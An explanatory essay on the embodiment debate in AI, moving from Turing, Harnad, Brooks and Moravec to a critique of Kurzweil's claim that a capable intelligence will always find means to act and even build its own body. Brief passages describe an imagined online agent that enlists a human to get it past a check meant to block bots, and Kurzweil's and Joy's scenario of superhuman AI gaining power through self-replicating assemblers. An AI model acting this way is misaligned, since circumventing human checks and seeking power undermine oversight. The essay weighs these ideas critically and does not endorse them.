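# Does Artificial Intelligence Need a Body to Affect the World? The Embodiment Debate and Kurzweil's Answer

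## Three questions about minds and bodies

Embodiment, in artificial intelligence and the philosophy of mind, means having a body with sensors that take in the surroundings and moving parts that change them. Researchers have disagreed since the first electronic computers about whether a machine can be intelligent without one. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil considered the narrower question of whether an intelligence needs a physical presence to affect the world, and answered no. Researchers can now test these views on existing programs, the best known of which have no body.

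Claude, a series of AI programs from Anthropic, is a convenient example. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how often prime numbers occur. Alpöge had found the proof by working with Claude. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language precise enough for a computer to check each step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians ran the proof through several checking programs and found every step valid.

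Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older Claude model, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month that year. The shop had a small refrigerator, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet. The program chose the stock, set the prices, looked up suppliers on the web and wrote to a firm called Andon Labs when the shelves needed filling. Its written instructions described it as a "digital agent" and stated that people at Andon Labs would do physical work for an hourly fee. The goods and customers were real, but the email tool sent no real emails, and Andon Labs also posed as the wholesaler without telling the program.

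Although the version of Claude that worked on the proof may not have been Sonnet 3.7, the two cases together give a fair picture of a program on a server that can prove theorems and place orders but cannot pick up a cup. Whether such a program lacks anything that matters depends on which of three questions we ask.

Does a mind need a body to come into being? Perhaps intelligence only develops in a creature that moves about, reaches for things and finds out what happens. Someone who believes this can still accept that a mind, once formed by having a body, might continue without that body.

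Does a mind need a body to understand what its words refer to? Claude could order a soft drink and a person would bring cans, but whether the word stood for anything to the program is a separate question. An episode from the shop shows how hard it is to tell. On 1 April 2025 Claude announced that it would deliver products to customers in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that it could not wear clothes or carry anything. Claude's announcement could be a sign that it had no idea what a body is, though some stroke patients insist that a paralysed arm still moves, and nobody concludes that they do not know what an arm is. Anthropic could not establish what triggered the episode, and I would not treat it as strong evidence either way.

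Does a mind need a body to change the world? This question is about means, and the shop is at least a small piece of evidence that the answer is no, since an AI without a body got the refrigerator filled.

Each step from one of these questions to the next needs its own argument, which people often leave out. They may say, for example, that a program has never held a cup, so it cannot know what a cup is, and so it can do nothing about cups.

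A human case shows that the three questions can have different answers. Suppose a woman breaks her neck at thirty and loses the use of her arms and legs. If minds need a moving body in order to form, hers had one. She still knows what a cup is and remembers what it was like to lift one. She can't lift one now, but she can ask a nurse to do it, and she can hire a builder or run a company. She still sees and hears, and she remembers thirty years of handling things, so we can't draw conclusions from her case about a mind that never had a body. But it does show that a person can lose the ability to move without losing understanding or influence over material things. A robot vacuum cleaner, by contrast, has a body and changes the floor every day, but hardly anyone would say it understands what a carpet is.

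The questions are partly related. If no mind can form without a body, no bodiless mind can act. But even if we don't call a program a mind, we can ask what it can bring about, and the staff who restocked the refrigerator did not have to answer the philosophical questions first. Poor understanding would matter to them only if it led to bad orders. Claude did make bad decisions, such as selling metal cubes for less than it had paid, but it had quoted prices without doing any research, which looks more like poor business practice than a poor understanding of metal.

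### Language models, agents and robot controllers

Claude and the programs behind other modern chatbots are language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers arranged in layers. Engineers train it to predict how a passage of text continues. A training procedure compares each prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the next prediction, repeating this over an enormous body of writing. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, point out that such models use none of the hand-built grammars and logical rules that dominated AI research in the late twentieth century. The models turn words into lists of numbers, and a mechanism called attention lets the network weigh the words of a passage against each other. Many models also accept images, but a language model on its own only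 produces text in response to its input.

An AI agent is a language model with tools and a goal. The model writes a request, such as a web search for a supplier. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes the next request. This repeats for as many steps as the job takes. In the shop, the tools were web search, the email channel, a way to talk to customers, control over the checkout prices and a set of notes. The notes were necessary because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once.

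Commercial agents work in much the same way. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job* describes an agent that acts through connected apps and a web browser, with the user deciding what it can access and when it must ask for approval. What an agent can do therefore depends a good deal on what people have connected it to, as well as on how capable the model is.

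A robot controller is a program that turns sensor readings into commands for motors. To pick up a cup, it might take in a camera image, the angles of the arm's joints and the pressure at the fingertips, then command a small movement, measure again and correct. It does this many times a second because a slipping cup could fall before a slower controller corrected its grip. An agent writing an order can take a minute without making the result worse. This difference in timing is one reason why skill at writing does not automatically carry over to grasping.

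An AI system can run on a server and still have a body, because a robot's controller does not have to be inside the robot. In *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence*, an essay written in 2011, the roboticist Rodney Brooks described research robots whose "brains" ran in racks of computers elsewhere in the laboratory, or in the cloud. A program in a distant data centre that receives images from a robot's cameras and moves its arm has a body in every sense that matters here. Claude had no body in the shop, even though the refrigerator stood in its maker's office.

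### Physical, simulated and borrowed bodies

A robot has a physical body, but a program can also have a simulated one. Software computes the simulated body's weight, friction and joint movement, and sends the program what the body would see and touch. The program can learn to walk in the simulation by falling over thousands of times without breaking anything.

How much a simulated body matters depends on the question. It cannot lift a cup outside the computer, so by itself it gives no power over the material world. It might still help a great deal in forming a mind. If bodies matter because they link moving with sensing, a good simulation can provide that link. But a simulation is unlikely to satisfy people who think bodies matter because living things get hungry, get hurt and can die, since it only represents those conditions as numbers.

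A mind can also act through bodies that belong to someone else. An effector is whatever carries out an action for a mind, such as a hand. A door lock or factory machine that takes commands over a network can be one, and so can a person who takes instructions for pay. By June 2026 Andon Labs had moved on from the refrigerator to shops and cafés directed by AI agents. In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, Lichtenberg (2026) describes how the agent in charge of a café advertised for a barista, screened the applications, interviewed people by telephone and made offers. The firm's co-founder, Lukas Petersson, joked that "there's no API for a coffee maker". An API is the set of commands one program uses to operate another, and a barista can operate a machine that has none.

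Unlike a hand, a barista who acts for an AI can misunderstand, refuse or resign. At the San Francisco shop, where an agent named Luna hired two full-time workers, the agent also depends on a human company, because Andon Labs is the legal employer and guarantees the wages. The case shows that software can recruit and direct people when a firm sets it up to do so, but not that it could do so unaided.

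Pothos and Widdows argue that written tests for the British civil service encouraged people to see the person who could describe a boiler fault in writing and order the parts as more intelligent than the person who mended it. An AI agent can now do a fair share of the describing and ordering, but somebody still has to mend the boiler. Pothos and Widdows trace the present limits of chatbots to their lack of a body and their apparent lack of awareness. That is a claim about what intelligence consists of, and one could accept it and still expect an AI agent to get the parts delivered.

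### Turing's two routes

The choice between building a mind with or without a body is about as old as the field. The British mathematician Alan Turing described both options in *Intelligent Machinery*, a paper written in 1948 but not published until 1970. One option, as Brooks recounts it, was to take a whole man and replace every part with machinery, such as television cameras, microphones, loudspeakers, wheels and motor-driven devices for handling things. A digital computer would control it from a distance, since a computer of the time "would be of immense size". Turing conceded that the result would still have no contact with "food, sex, sport" and much else that interests people, but he thought this was probably the "sure" way to produce a thinking machine.

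Turing then rejected this approach as too slow and impractical. He thought it made more sense, for the time being, to see what one could do with a "brain" that was "more or less without a body". He proposed five fields for it: games such as chess and bridge, language learning, translation, cryptography and mathematics.

Most of these are attractive because a machine can do them without eyes. It can receive a chess position or a coded message complete, as a string of symbols, and return the answer the same way. Turing had doubts about language learning because it seemed to him to depend heavily on sense organs and movement. Language models have since become fluent from text without being able to move, so he appears to have overrated the obstacle to fluency. Whether he overrated the obstacle to understanding remains in dispute.

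In 1950 Turing returned to the subject and suggested writing a program to imitate a child's mind and then educating it, instead of writing one to imitate an adult's. The teacher would use rewards and punishments, but also instructions in some language, because rewards and punishments alone carry too little information. Turing thought the pupil could do without legs, and possibly without eyes. He pointed to Helen Keller, deaf and blind from infancy, as evidence that education can succeed if teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions.

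The example supports somewhat less than Turing wanted it to. Keller had hands, and her teacher spelled words into them while she touched the things they named. Her case shows that a mind can develop with far fewer senses than usual, but not that one can develop with none, which no human case could show. Turing also remarked that a machine without limbs could only obey commands of a rather intellectual kind, such as doing its homework. That is true of a machine that can communicate only with its teacher. If the same machine is connected to a supplier and a hired worker, it can also carry out a command like "restock the refrigerator."

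Turing ended the 1950 paper by recommending that researchers try two approaches. One was to start with an abstract activity like chess, and the other was to give the machine the best sense organs money could buy and teach it English by pointing at things and naming them. His earlier preference for the bodiless brain was thus a judgement about what engineers could build in 1948, and it doesn't support the idea that bodies are irrelevant to minds. If anything, his word "sure" suggests that he thought bodies mattered. Brooks, who has a stake in the debate because he spent his career on embodied robots, reads Turing as praising the embodied approach and then steering the field toward the other one. That reading seems fair, since games, translation and mathematics made up a large part of AI research in its first decade.

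Current language models combine the two proposals in a way Turing did not spell out. Pothos and Widdows compare them to his child machine because they start with few built-in procedures and learn from masses of examples. But the examples are mostly text, and the models, like the 1948 "brain", have almost no body.

There are now three competing positions on what a machine without a body can achieve. Some people hold that a mind must grow out of a body, because symbols mean nothing to a machine that has never tied them to things by sensing and handling them. Kurzweil holds that intelligence is the central concern, and that a capable enough mind will find its own means of acting on the world. Others accept that a machine without a body may think well and even give orders, but argue on practical grounds that thinking cannot replace experiments, construction and repair.

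## The case that a mind must grow out of a body

The view that a mind must grow out of a body is a claim about how minds come to exist and understand things, which is stronger than the claim that robots are useful. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) gives a recent version and rejects the idea that installing a large model on a robot would be enough. On this account, intelligence comes from a closed loop in which a creature perceives, acts, and perceives the result. Its shape, its strength and the laws of physics limit what it can try, and it learns by trying. A program that only takes in data other people collected has no such loop.

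The arguments for this view come from philosophy, psychology and robotics. If correct, they would prove different things, and some require much less of a body than others.

### Skill that resists rules

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who taught at Berkeley, argued that experts no longer rely on the rules they followed as beginners. He was disputing an assumption, common among AI researchers of the 1960s and 1970s, that an expert's skill consists of facts and rules that a programmer could get out of the expert and write down. A learner driver may follow a rule such as changing gear at a certain speed. An experienced driver listens to the engine, feels the slope and changes gear without consulting a rule. If you ask that driver for the rule, you will probably get the beginner's one, which the driver stopped using years ago.

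Following a rule also requires knowing when it applies. A driver told to "brake if a person is about to step into the road" has to judge whether a man at the kerb is about to step out or is waiting for a bus. A further rule for making that judgement would need its own rule about exceptions. Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because they are already in a situation, with a body that has needs and habits, so they notice what matters without searching through a list of facts. In *Post-Embodied AI* (2004), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel calls this the most articulate defence of embodiment, though he disagrees with it. He reports that Dreyfus thought separating intelligence from the body made about as much sense as separating cognition from memory.

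The argument has held up well as a case against hand-written rules. Goertzel describes Cyc, a project whose staff wrote down common sense as statements in formal logic. By 2004 it had well over a million of them, including 14 senses of the word "in", and Goertzel thought none of the 14 quite captured what "in" means. But a machine may still learn from examples a skill that nobody can write as rules, as neural networks do when they learn to recognise faces. Dreyfus later answered that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared their needs and had something like their body. That is possible, but the difficulty of writing down rules does little to support it.

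### Words that lead only to other words

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols inside a machine could mean anything to the machine itself. He started from a thought experiment in which the philosopher John Searle imagines sitting in a room, receiving messages in Chinese, and following instructions for which Chinese symbols to send back. The instructions are so good that Chinese speakers outside think a native speaker wrote the replies, but Searle understands none of the messages. He argues that a computer running the same instructions would not understand them either, because it would only be doing what he does.

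Harnad's own example is a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Someone using it to learn Chinese as a second language could keep looking up one meaningless string after another without learning what any of them meant. They might just manage it, since people have deciphered ancient scripts, but those people already had a language and knew what the world contains. Harnad thinks no one could learn Chinese as a first language this way, and that a machine with nothing but symbols is in the same position.

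He also proposed a solution, which he illustrated with the word "horse". A horse casts an image on the eye, and we can tell two horses apart by comparing their images. Comparing images is not enough to recognise horses as a kind, because the images of horses, mules and donkeys blend into one another. We also need a detector that keeps only the features that reliably separate horses from everything we might confuse with them. The name "horse" then attaches to the detector's output. If "stripes" has a detector too, a person can learn "zebra" from the description "horse with stripes" and recognise a zebra at first sight. Therefore, only a basic vocabulary has to connect directly to the senses, and other words can get their meaning from it.

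Harnad thought engineers could not simply build the symbol system first and plug in a camera later, because picking out the things that words refer to is most of what cognition has to do.

Harnad's solution may require only part of a body. The learner in his horse example needs an eye and a teacher who corrects mistakes, but not legs. Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn the detectors from images paired with names, and engineers have since trained image recognisers in roughly this way. A fixed camera might therefore be enough to ground the word "horse", though it is harder to see how it could ground "slippery".

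Language models raise the problem in a new form because they produce fluent text after training on little more than words linked to other words. Harnad replies in *A mortal, brainstorming with two superhuman LLMs*, a 2026 blog post, that the models "cheat". They are trained on the writings of countless people whose words did connect to things, and their fluency comes from the structure of all that language. If he is right, fluency is poor evidence of grounding. Researchers can test whether the models have nevertheless picked up knowledge of the physical world.

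Goertzel accepts that grounding matters, but treats it more as a question of effort. To a system with no senses, "apple" is a word related to other words. Someone who has eaten apples also knows how stems curve and how the bitterness of an unripe apple differs from that of other fruit. Writing all this down would be possible but would take far too long, because most people have never put it into words. In his example, if Ben gives Izabela a ball, he no longer has the ball, but if he gives her a cold, he may well still have the cold. A programmer can add a rule for solid objects, and then exceptions to the rule, but a child learns the difference by watching and handling things.

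### Robots without a model of the world

A conventional robot of the 1980s used its sensors to build a description of its surroundings, planned a series of actions from that description, and then carried them out. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) argued that relying on such a description was a mistake, because no single description suits every purpose. In a standard AI puzzle, for example, a monkey has to stand on a box to reach some bananas, and the program receives a description of the boxes, the bananas and what is above what. That description is no use for deciding whether the bananas are rotten. Brooks wrote that "the world is its own best model" because it is always up to date, and he proposed that the robot look again whenever it needed a detail instead of storing it.

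His first robot, Allen, had a ring of sonar sensors and three layers of control, each of which linked sensing to movement.

The bottom layer kept the robot from hitting things. It treated each sonar echo as a push away from whatever had caused it, which weakened with the square of the distance. It added up the pushes and, if the total was large enough, moved the robot in the resulting direction. A separate reflex stopped the robot if it was moving forward and something was directly ahead. With this layer alone, Allen stood in the middle of a room until somebody came near, then moved away.

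The middle layer made Allen wander by picking a random direction every ten seconds or so and adding it to the pushes from obstacles. The combined heading replaced the one from the bottom layer, but the stop reflex worked as before. The top layer used the sonar to look for distant places and steer towards them. Its heading replaced the random one, but the pushes from obstacles still often bent the robot's path, so the top layer measured how far Allen had actually travelled and sent corrections. Allen crossed rooms without bumping into people, though its program contained no map or list of objects.

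In most of these robots, a higher layer could take over a lower layer's connection for only two clock ticks, or about eight hundredths of a second, so it had to keep sending messages to stay in control. If it stopped, the lower layer carried on, so the robot could still avoid walls when a higher layer failed.

A later robot, Herbert, went round offices collecting empty drink cans, and its separate behaviours exchanged no internal messages. One behaviour looked for cans and turned the robot until its arm faced one. The arm's own behaviours monitored the wheels and began to search when the wheels stopped turning. The hand closed when anything broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so a person could hand Herbert a can and the robot would take it, though nobody had programmed it to do this.

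These robots are good evidence that a machine can move competently without a central model of the world. It is much less clear whether the same method leads to reasoning. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, agreed that a startling amount of intelligent activity needs no thought, but argued that a creature without concepts is limited in what it can do. Brooks himself admitted that combining simple behaviours was not guaranteed to produce useful results, and he listed getting more than about a dozen of them to cooperate as an unsolved problem. He thought his opponents were no better off, since they had shown clever reasoning only in very simplified worlds and were also hoping it would generalise. By 2016 he sounded disappointed. The blog Artificial Human Companions quotes him telling an interviewer that "not much progress was made".

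### Kittens and walking machines

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein published an experiment that supporters of embodiment still cite. They reared kittens in the dark, then placed pairs of them in a lit carousel for about three hours a day. One kitten walked around in a harness, and a mechanical linkage passed its movements to a small gondola carrying the other. Both kittens saw much the same striped walls go by, but only the walking kitten changed its view by its own movement.

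The walkers learned to put out their paws as a surface approached, to blink at an object coming towards them, and to avoid an apparent drop beneath a sheet of glass. The passengers did not, apparently because seeing the world go past was not enough to teach them to guide their movements by sight.

The result is impressive, but Held and Hein measured a fairly narrow set of abilities. All of their tests measured how well the kittens used vision to guide movement, which is where we would most expect the passengers to fall behind. Held and Hein did not show that the passengers were worse at telling a triangle from a square. The passengers also caught up after about two days of running freely in the light, which suggests that they lacked practice in using sight to guide their paws and otherwise had fairly normal minds.

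People born with severe physical disabilities are better evidence on whether reasoning needs movement. Children who can never crawl or walk because of muscle disease, and children born without arms or legs, can learn to talk and reason normally. This is strong evidence against any theory that thought develops from walking or grasping in particular. It is weaker evidence against the theory that thought develops from a loop between acting and sensing, because these children still turn their eyes and heads, feel touch, and learn that crying brings a parent. Nobody has observed a human mind that developed without such a loop, so the claim that a mind needs one remains untested in people.

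The passive walking machine shows that a body can do work that engineers might otherwise give to a controller. A wagon wheel without its rim can roll on its spokes, but it loses some speed each time a spoke hits the ground. On level ground it soon stops, while on a gentle slope gravity restores the lost speed and the wheel settles into a steady roll. The machine in McGeer's *Passive Dynamic Walking* (1990) is in effect two of these spokes, hinged at the hip and given curved feet. While one leg rolls forward over its foot, the other swings through like a pendulum in time to take the weight. The mass and shape of the legs set the rhythm without a computer.

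McGeer started his machine by hand at the top of a ramp, and after a few steps it settled into a steady walk. On a slope of 2.5 per cent it moved at 0.46 metres per second. He calculated that 70 per cent of a disturbance to its speed would remain after one step, which leaves about a sixth after five. Collins, Wisse and Ruina (2001) later built a more human-looking version with knees and arms. It stood 85 centimetres tall and walked down a slope of 3.1 degrees on 1.3 watts, all from gravity.

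Passive walkers can only walk downhill unless engineers add power. *Actuating a Simple 3D Passive Dynamic Walker* describes one that, with motors added, walked on flat ground and up a small slope. Its controllers were relatively easy to create because the mechanical design was good. So anyone who looks only at the brain to explain walking will probably overestimate its role. Extending this conclusion to thinking would be a stretch, because a passive walker has no mind and no one has shown that the shape of our legs gives us similar help with algebra.

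### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This observation is now known as Moravec's paradox. Computers were already far better than people at arithmetic. In the nineteenth century William Shanks spent years calculating pi by hand to 707 digits, of which only the first 527 were correct. In 1989 a computer produced more than a billion digits in a few months, but no robot of that time could tidy up toys as well as a toddler.

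The usual explanation is evolutionary. Over hundreds of millions of years, natural selection made our ancestors very good at seeing, balancing and grabbing things. We do most of the work involved without being aware of it, so these skills feel effortless and are hard to copy. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people do it slowly and badly, so a machine can beat us without being very good at it.

Brooks turned this into an argument about how to build AI. By his dates, single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, fish about 550 million years ago, and writing less than 5,000 years ago. He inferred that language and reason must be "rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available", and concluded that researchers should work on the abilities that took evolution so long.

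The dates support this argument less than they seem to. On Brooks's timeline, nearly 3 billion of the 3.5 billion years of evolution had passed before the first fish, so most of the time went into cells and plants, and little of it into animals that move and see. A step may also have taken a long time because it was unlikely or because natural selection did not favour it, rather than because it was difficult to engineer. Brooks considered the objection that symbols might be the key invention, since progress sped up so much once they existed. He answered that robots built around symbols performed worse than his own. That was a fair point about robots in 1990, but it does not settle what reasoning depends on.

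*Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* explains the gap less philosophically, as a shortage of computing power. Personal computers in 1999 were about as powerful as an insect's nervous system and a million times too weak to do the job of a human brain. The essay predicted that two or three decades of further growth would make up the difference. If computing power is the main explanation, the paradox describes a stage in the development of computers and is weak evidence about the nature of minds.

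Moravec's paradox is awkward evidence for the claim that reasoning grows out of movement, since it holds that machines can get very good at reasoning while remaining bad at moving. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found by working with Claude is a more extreme example than any Moravec had. A defender of embodiment can reply that Claude learned mathematics from people with bodies. That seems right, but it implies that a mind can pass on what it gained from having a body to another that never had one.

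### Building a mind and running it

In *The Need For a Body*, an essay on his website The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly says he thinks an AI meant to work closely with people will probably need a body. A toddler learns about gravity, distance, and cause and effect from everyday life. A body supplies a constant stream of sensations, and having to respond in real time forces a creature to anticipate. The body need not look human and could consist of thousands of sensors spread over many machines.

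Kelly then describes another view, that an AI might need a body only once. After it had learned how the world behaves, its makers could copy that knowledge into minds without bodies. The body would then be scaffolding for the mind, "needed to create it, but not needed to operate it." Kelly has doubts, because he suspects that a human mind without a body would not stay sane for long. But there is no obvious reason a program would share that weakness. Kelly also accepts that some intelligences will not need a body for what they do.

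Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) go further in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report from an August 2025 workshop. They hypothesise that embodiment is necessary, though perhaps not sufficient, for general intelligence. They point out that the only agreed examples of intelligent agents have bodies, and that the complex behaviour of chimpanzees or dolphins is evolutionarily continuous with our own. They suggest that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence, and that real general intelligence may require a body.

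It is hard to show from known examples that general intelligence requires a body, because those examples share many other traits. All of them also consist of living cells and descend from other animals, yet few people would say that general intelligence requires animal ancestors. The hypothesis is also less restrictive than it sounds, because Fellous and colleagues count simulated systems as embodied if they sense their surroundings and act on them. A program that learned everything inside a realistic simulation could meet their condition without a physical body.

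Neuroscience offers some more direct support. Kremelberg, in *Embodiment as a Necessary A Priori of General Intelligence*, cites research in which understanding language involves some of the same brain areas as perceiving and moving. Kremelberg concludes from this that an artificial body should be as similar as possible to a human one. But human brains evolved to control bodies before anyone spoke, so we would expect language to reuse those older areas even if it could also develop without them. Kremelberg partly concedes this, adding that embodied experience may at least be an efficient route to meaning if it is not the only one.

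Goertzel also argues for a body on grounds of efficiency. He holds that a body is valuable for general intelligence but not strictly necessary, and that trying to do entirely without one would be foolish. Learning to control limbs helps a mind learn to plan, and keeping track of its own body helps it learn to keep track of its own thoughts. He would give a young AI a body, conversation and databases all at once. The body need not have every human sense, and he would rather build "a digital Helen Keller", a robot with sensitive skin, than one with a camera and a few bump sensors.

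Goertzel also suspected that teaching an AI by conversation alone would be painfully slow. Language models have since partly avoided this problem by training on far more language than anyone could say to them. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) still defends a moderate embodied view, in which a body provides structures of thought that training on language cannot. It also describes the need for a body as more contested than the need for grounding or causal reasoning, and leaves open whether a system without a body lacks part of general intelligence or just has a different kind.

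### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, try to keep Harnad's point about meaning without requiring a body. They define grounding as tying symbols consistently to something outside the symbols, and embodiment as presence in physical space. They count an agent as intelligent if it has motivation, can predict, understands cause and effect, and learns from experience.

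Ma and Narayanan argue that motivation and learning both need grounding, because something outside the symbols has to make one state better than another. To understand causes, an agent has to act in an environment that responds consistently. Prediction needs no grounding, since language models predict text very well from its statistics. None of this seems to require a physical body. Some biologists and philosophers tie intelligence to the struggle to stay alive, but Ma and Narayanan see survival as one very difficult goal among others and think a sufficiently demanding digital goal could take its place.

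One illustration is an imaginary agent that has to earn a certain amount of money in a fixed time. It runs on a server, writes its own tools and sells small programs or data processing over the internet. It compares its earnings from each line of work and does more of what pays. When it has to transfer money or pass a check that blocks bots, it asks a cooperative human, who follows instructions and contributes no ideas.

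The conclusion depends heavily on the list of four properties, as Ma and Narayanan acknowledge. Brooks could add the ability to get around in a changing physical world, and the argument would fail. It is also unclear which words an online agent could ground. When a program it runs fails, the word "error" refers to something the agent can check. "File" and "price" also refer to things it can check. It is much less clear what would ground "heavy", and the agent could not build it from "file" and "price" the way Harnad builds "zebra" from "horse" and "stripes".

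Ma and Narayanan have two replies to this sort of worry. First, an agent that does not live in the physical world can be intelligent without any feel for it. Second, recordings can carry a lot of physical information. A standard theorem shows that a continuous signal can be reconstructed exactly from separate samples taken at more than twice its highest frequency, so being digital is not in itself an obstacle. Some AI systems have also learned about gravity from images alone. But Ma and Narayanan concede that learning this way is extremely inefficient and that a body may be the only practical way to acquire physical intuition, which brings them close to Goertzel's position.

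They also expect artificial intelligence to arise first in systems with bodies. They seem to concede too much here, at least if we count the strongest models of 2026 as intelligent, because those models were trained mostly on text and images.

### What a finished mind needs in order to act

Even if no mind can form and no word can have meaning without a body, as the arguments for embodiment claim, it does not follow that a mind needs a body to act once it exists. Kelly's scaffolding illustrates this, but the point holds even for a system that understands nothing.

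One of the messages Searle sends out of the Chinese room could be an order for forty chairs. Searle wouldn't know that he had ordered chairs, but a furniture maker who reads Chinese would still deliver them. Harnad objects that the meaning of such symbols is "parasitic" on the people who interpret them, but that meaning is enough for the furniture maker to fill the order.

Brooks's robots do not show that an AI needs its own body to affect the world. Grasping a can takes a hand and quick reflexes, but a hired worker can supply both. Software can also act directly on other software. Etzioni's *Intelligence without Robots* (1993) answered Brooks by proposing operating systems and databases as real environments for agents. Etzioni and Weld's *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (1994) described a working agent of this kind, whose effectors included email and file transfer and whose sensors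 included internet search services.

A lack of bodily experience might make a program's actions worse. A program with no sense of size could order chairs that do not fit through the door. Observation can show how often this happens and whether measuring the door solves it, and the answers may differ by job.

Dreyfus's argument probably comes closest to showing a limit on what an AI without a body can do. If nobody can put a welder's skill into words, then an AI cannot talk a novice through a difficult weld, however much it has read. It would have to hire or persuade a skilled welder, or get the use of a welding machine. Dreyfus's account of skill gives us no reason to think it couldn't, so the argument doesn't show that the AI is powerless.

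## Kurzweil's position: intelligence is the central concern

Kurzweil's argument is about what a mind can do once it exists. He makes it in a few sentences of *The Singularity Is Near*, under the heading "Robotics: Strong AI". The chapter covers three technologies he expected to transform the first half of this century: genetics, nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) and robotics, or GNR for short. He thought robotics would matter most, but he found the word slightly misleading because the real issue was strong AI, his term for artificial intelligence that exceeds human intelligence. He wrote that the standard reason for talking about robots was that intelligence needs a physical presence to affect the world, and he disagreed.

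Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, had used the same three letters five years earlier. In *Why the future doesn’t need us*, Joy (2000) dated his worries to a conversation in a hotel bar in autumn 1998, in which Kurzweil told John Searle that people would become robots or merge with them, and Searle answered that robots could not be conscious. Kurzweil gave Joy part of his next book, and reading it convinced Joy that it understated the dangers.

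Joy grouped the three technologies because their products could copy themselves, so one robot or microbe could become many, unlike a bomb, which explodes only once. He had worked on computer networks for much of his career, and he thought runaway copying there could at worst disable a machine or bring down a network. In the new technologies, he thought, it could do serious damage in the physical world. He also thought people could use these technologies with knowledge alone, without large facilities or rare materials.

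Joy therefore only partly fits the standard view that Kurzweil rejected. He treated physical damage as much worse than damage to a network. But if knowledge alone is enough to cause physical damage, then someone with the right knowledge and very little equipment is already powerful, which is close to Kurzweil's view of intelligence.

In the passage, Kurzweil claims that intelligence matters more than physical presence. He also claims that intelligence "will inherently find a way to influence the world", and will create its own body if it needs one. His third claim is that physical skill is itself a fundamental part of intelligence, and he cites the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement. These claims need separate tests, since intelligence could matter more than a body even if an intelligent system couldn't always get one.

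### Intelligence against physical presence

Kurzweil's main reason for the first claim is that a more intelligent process will outcompete a less intelligent one. He had said much the same in a Forbes interview about his previous book, where he argued that entities much smarter than humans would be "where power lies" and would end up with all the political power. A mailing-list contributor called Hal discussed the interview at the time.

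In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil also wrote that the technologically more sophisticated civilisation always wins, citing modern humans meeting the Neanderthals and Europeans meeting the peoples of the Americas. The second example does not support a claim about intelligence, because Europeans were no more intelligent than the people they conquered. They had steel, horses and ocean-going ships, and they carried smallpox, which killed a great many people regardless of how intelligent either side was. If anything, the conquest shows how much physical means can matter when the two sides are equally intelligent.

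A comparison with other apes would have supported Kurzweil's argument better, though it does not isolate intelligence either. Chimpanzees are stronger than people, yet people decide whether the chimpanzees' forests are cut down. People also have speech, skilful hands and tools inherited from thousands of earlier generations. Dolphins have large brains but no hands, and they have built nothing. They may not be clever enough to build things, or hands may matter more than Kurzweil allowed.

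Kurzweil's claim is easier to defend if it means that intelligence is scarcer than the means of acting. What a mind can do depends on both, and more of one is worth little with almost none of the other. Kurzweil may have been right about which is scarcer, since the world already contains billions of people who can do physical work and many machines that take commands over a network. An AI that could make good use of them might gain more from better judgement than from an arm of its own. This version of the claim depends on what is available to the AI, so it could be true in a modern city and false on an empty planet.

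### Does intelligence always find a way?

The second claim bears most directly on whether a mind needs a body to act, and Kurzweil mostly asserts it without argument. Earlier in the chapter he writes that intelligence, if sufficiently advanced, is "smart enough to anticipate and overcome any obstacles that stand in its path." If "sufficiently advanced" means advanced enough to overcome any obstacle, the sentence is true by definition, but it gives no reason to think any real machine will be that advanced.

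The word "inherently" is also too strong. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, only chose chess moves, so it made no attempt to influence anything outside the game. A mind will look for ways to affect the outside world only if it has some aim there.

An intelligence also needs a way to get information out. The French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby was almost completely paralysed by a stroke, but he could still blink his left eye. He wrote a book by blinking when an assistant reciting the alphabet reached the letter he wanted. This example strongly supports Kurzweil's position, because Bauby could write a book while moving only one eyelid. But he also needed the assistant. If he had also lost control of his eyelid, being more intelligent would not have helped him, at least without doctors who could read signals from his brain.

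It seems likely that a capable AI with aims, a channel to the outside, and people or machines that respond to it will usually find a way to affect the world. Later writers have defended this weaker version of the claim in much more detail, while Kevin Kelly has attacked the stronger version as "thinkism", the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems.

Kurzweil does give one argument for the stronger version, in which an AI makes its own body. He expected a machine that reached human-level intelligence to surpass it quickly, because machines can copy their learning to one another, pool their computing power, remember exactly and work at their best all the time. The resulting superhuman AI could solve whatever design problems remained in nanotechnology, which would provide assemblers, tiny machines that turn information into physical products by putting molecules together. An AI in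 control of assemblers could make itself a body, or anything else it had a design for.

The plan depends on self-replication. Kurzweil explained in 1999 that machines this small are useful only in the trillions, and building them one at a time would cost far too much, so they have to build each other. This is a strength of the argument, because if one assembler can make a second, and the two can make four, somebody only has to do the difficult construction once.

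A finished design for an assembler is a computer file, and people or robots still have to build the first working copy with the tools in existing laboratories. They will probably need several attempts, since first versions of complicated machines seldom work. Kurzweil covers the design but says very little about building the first copy.

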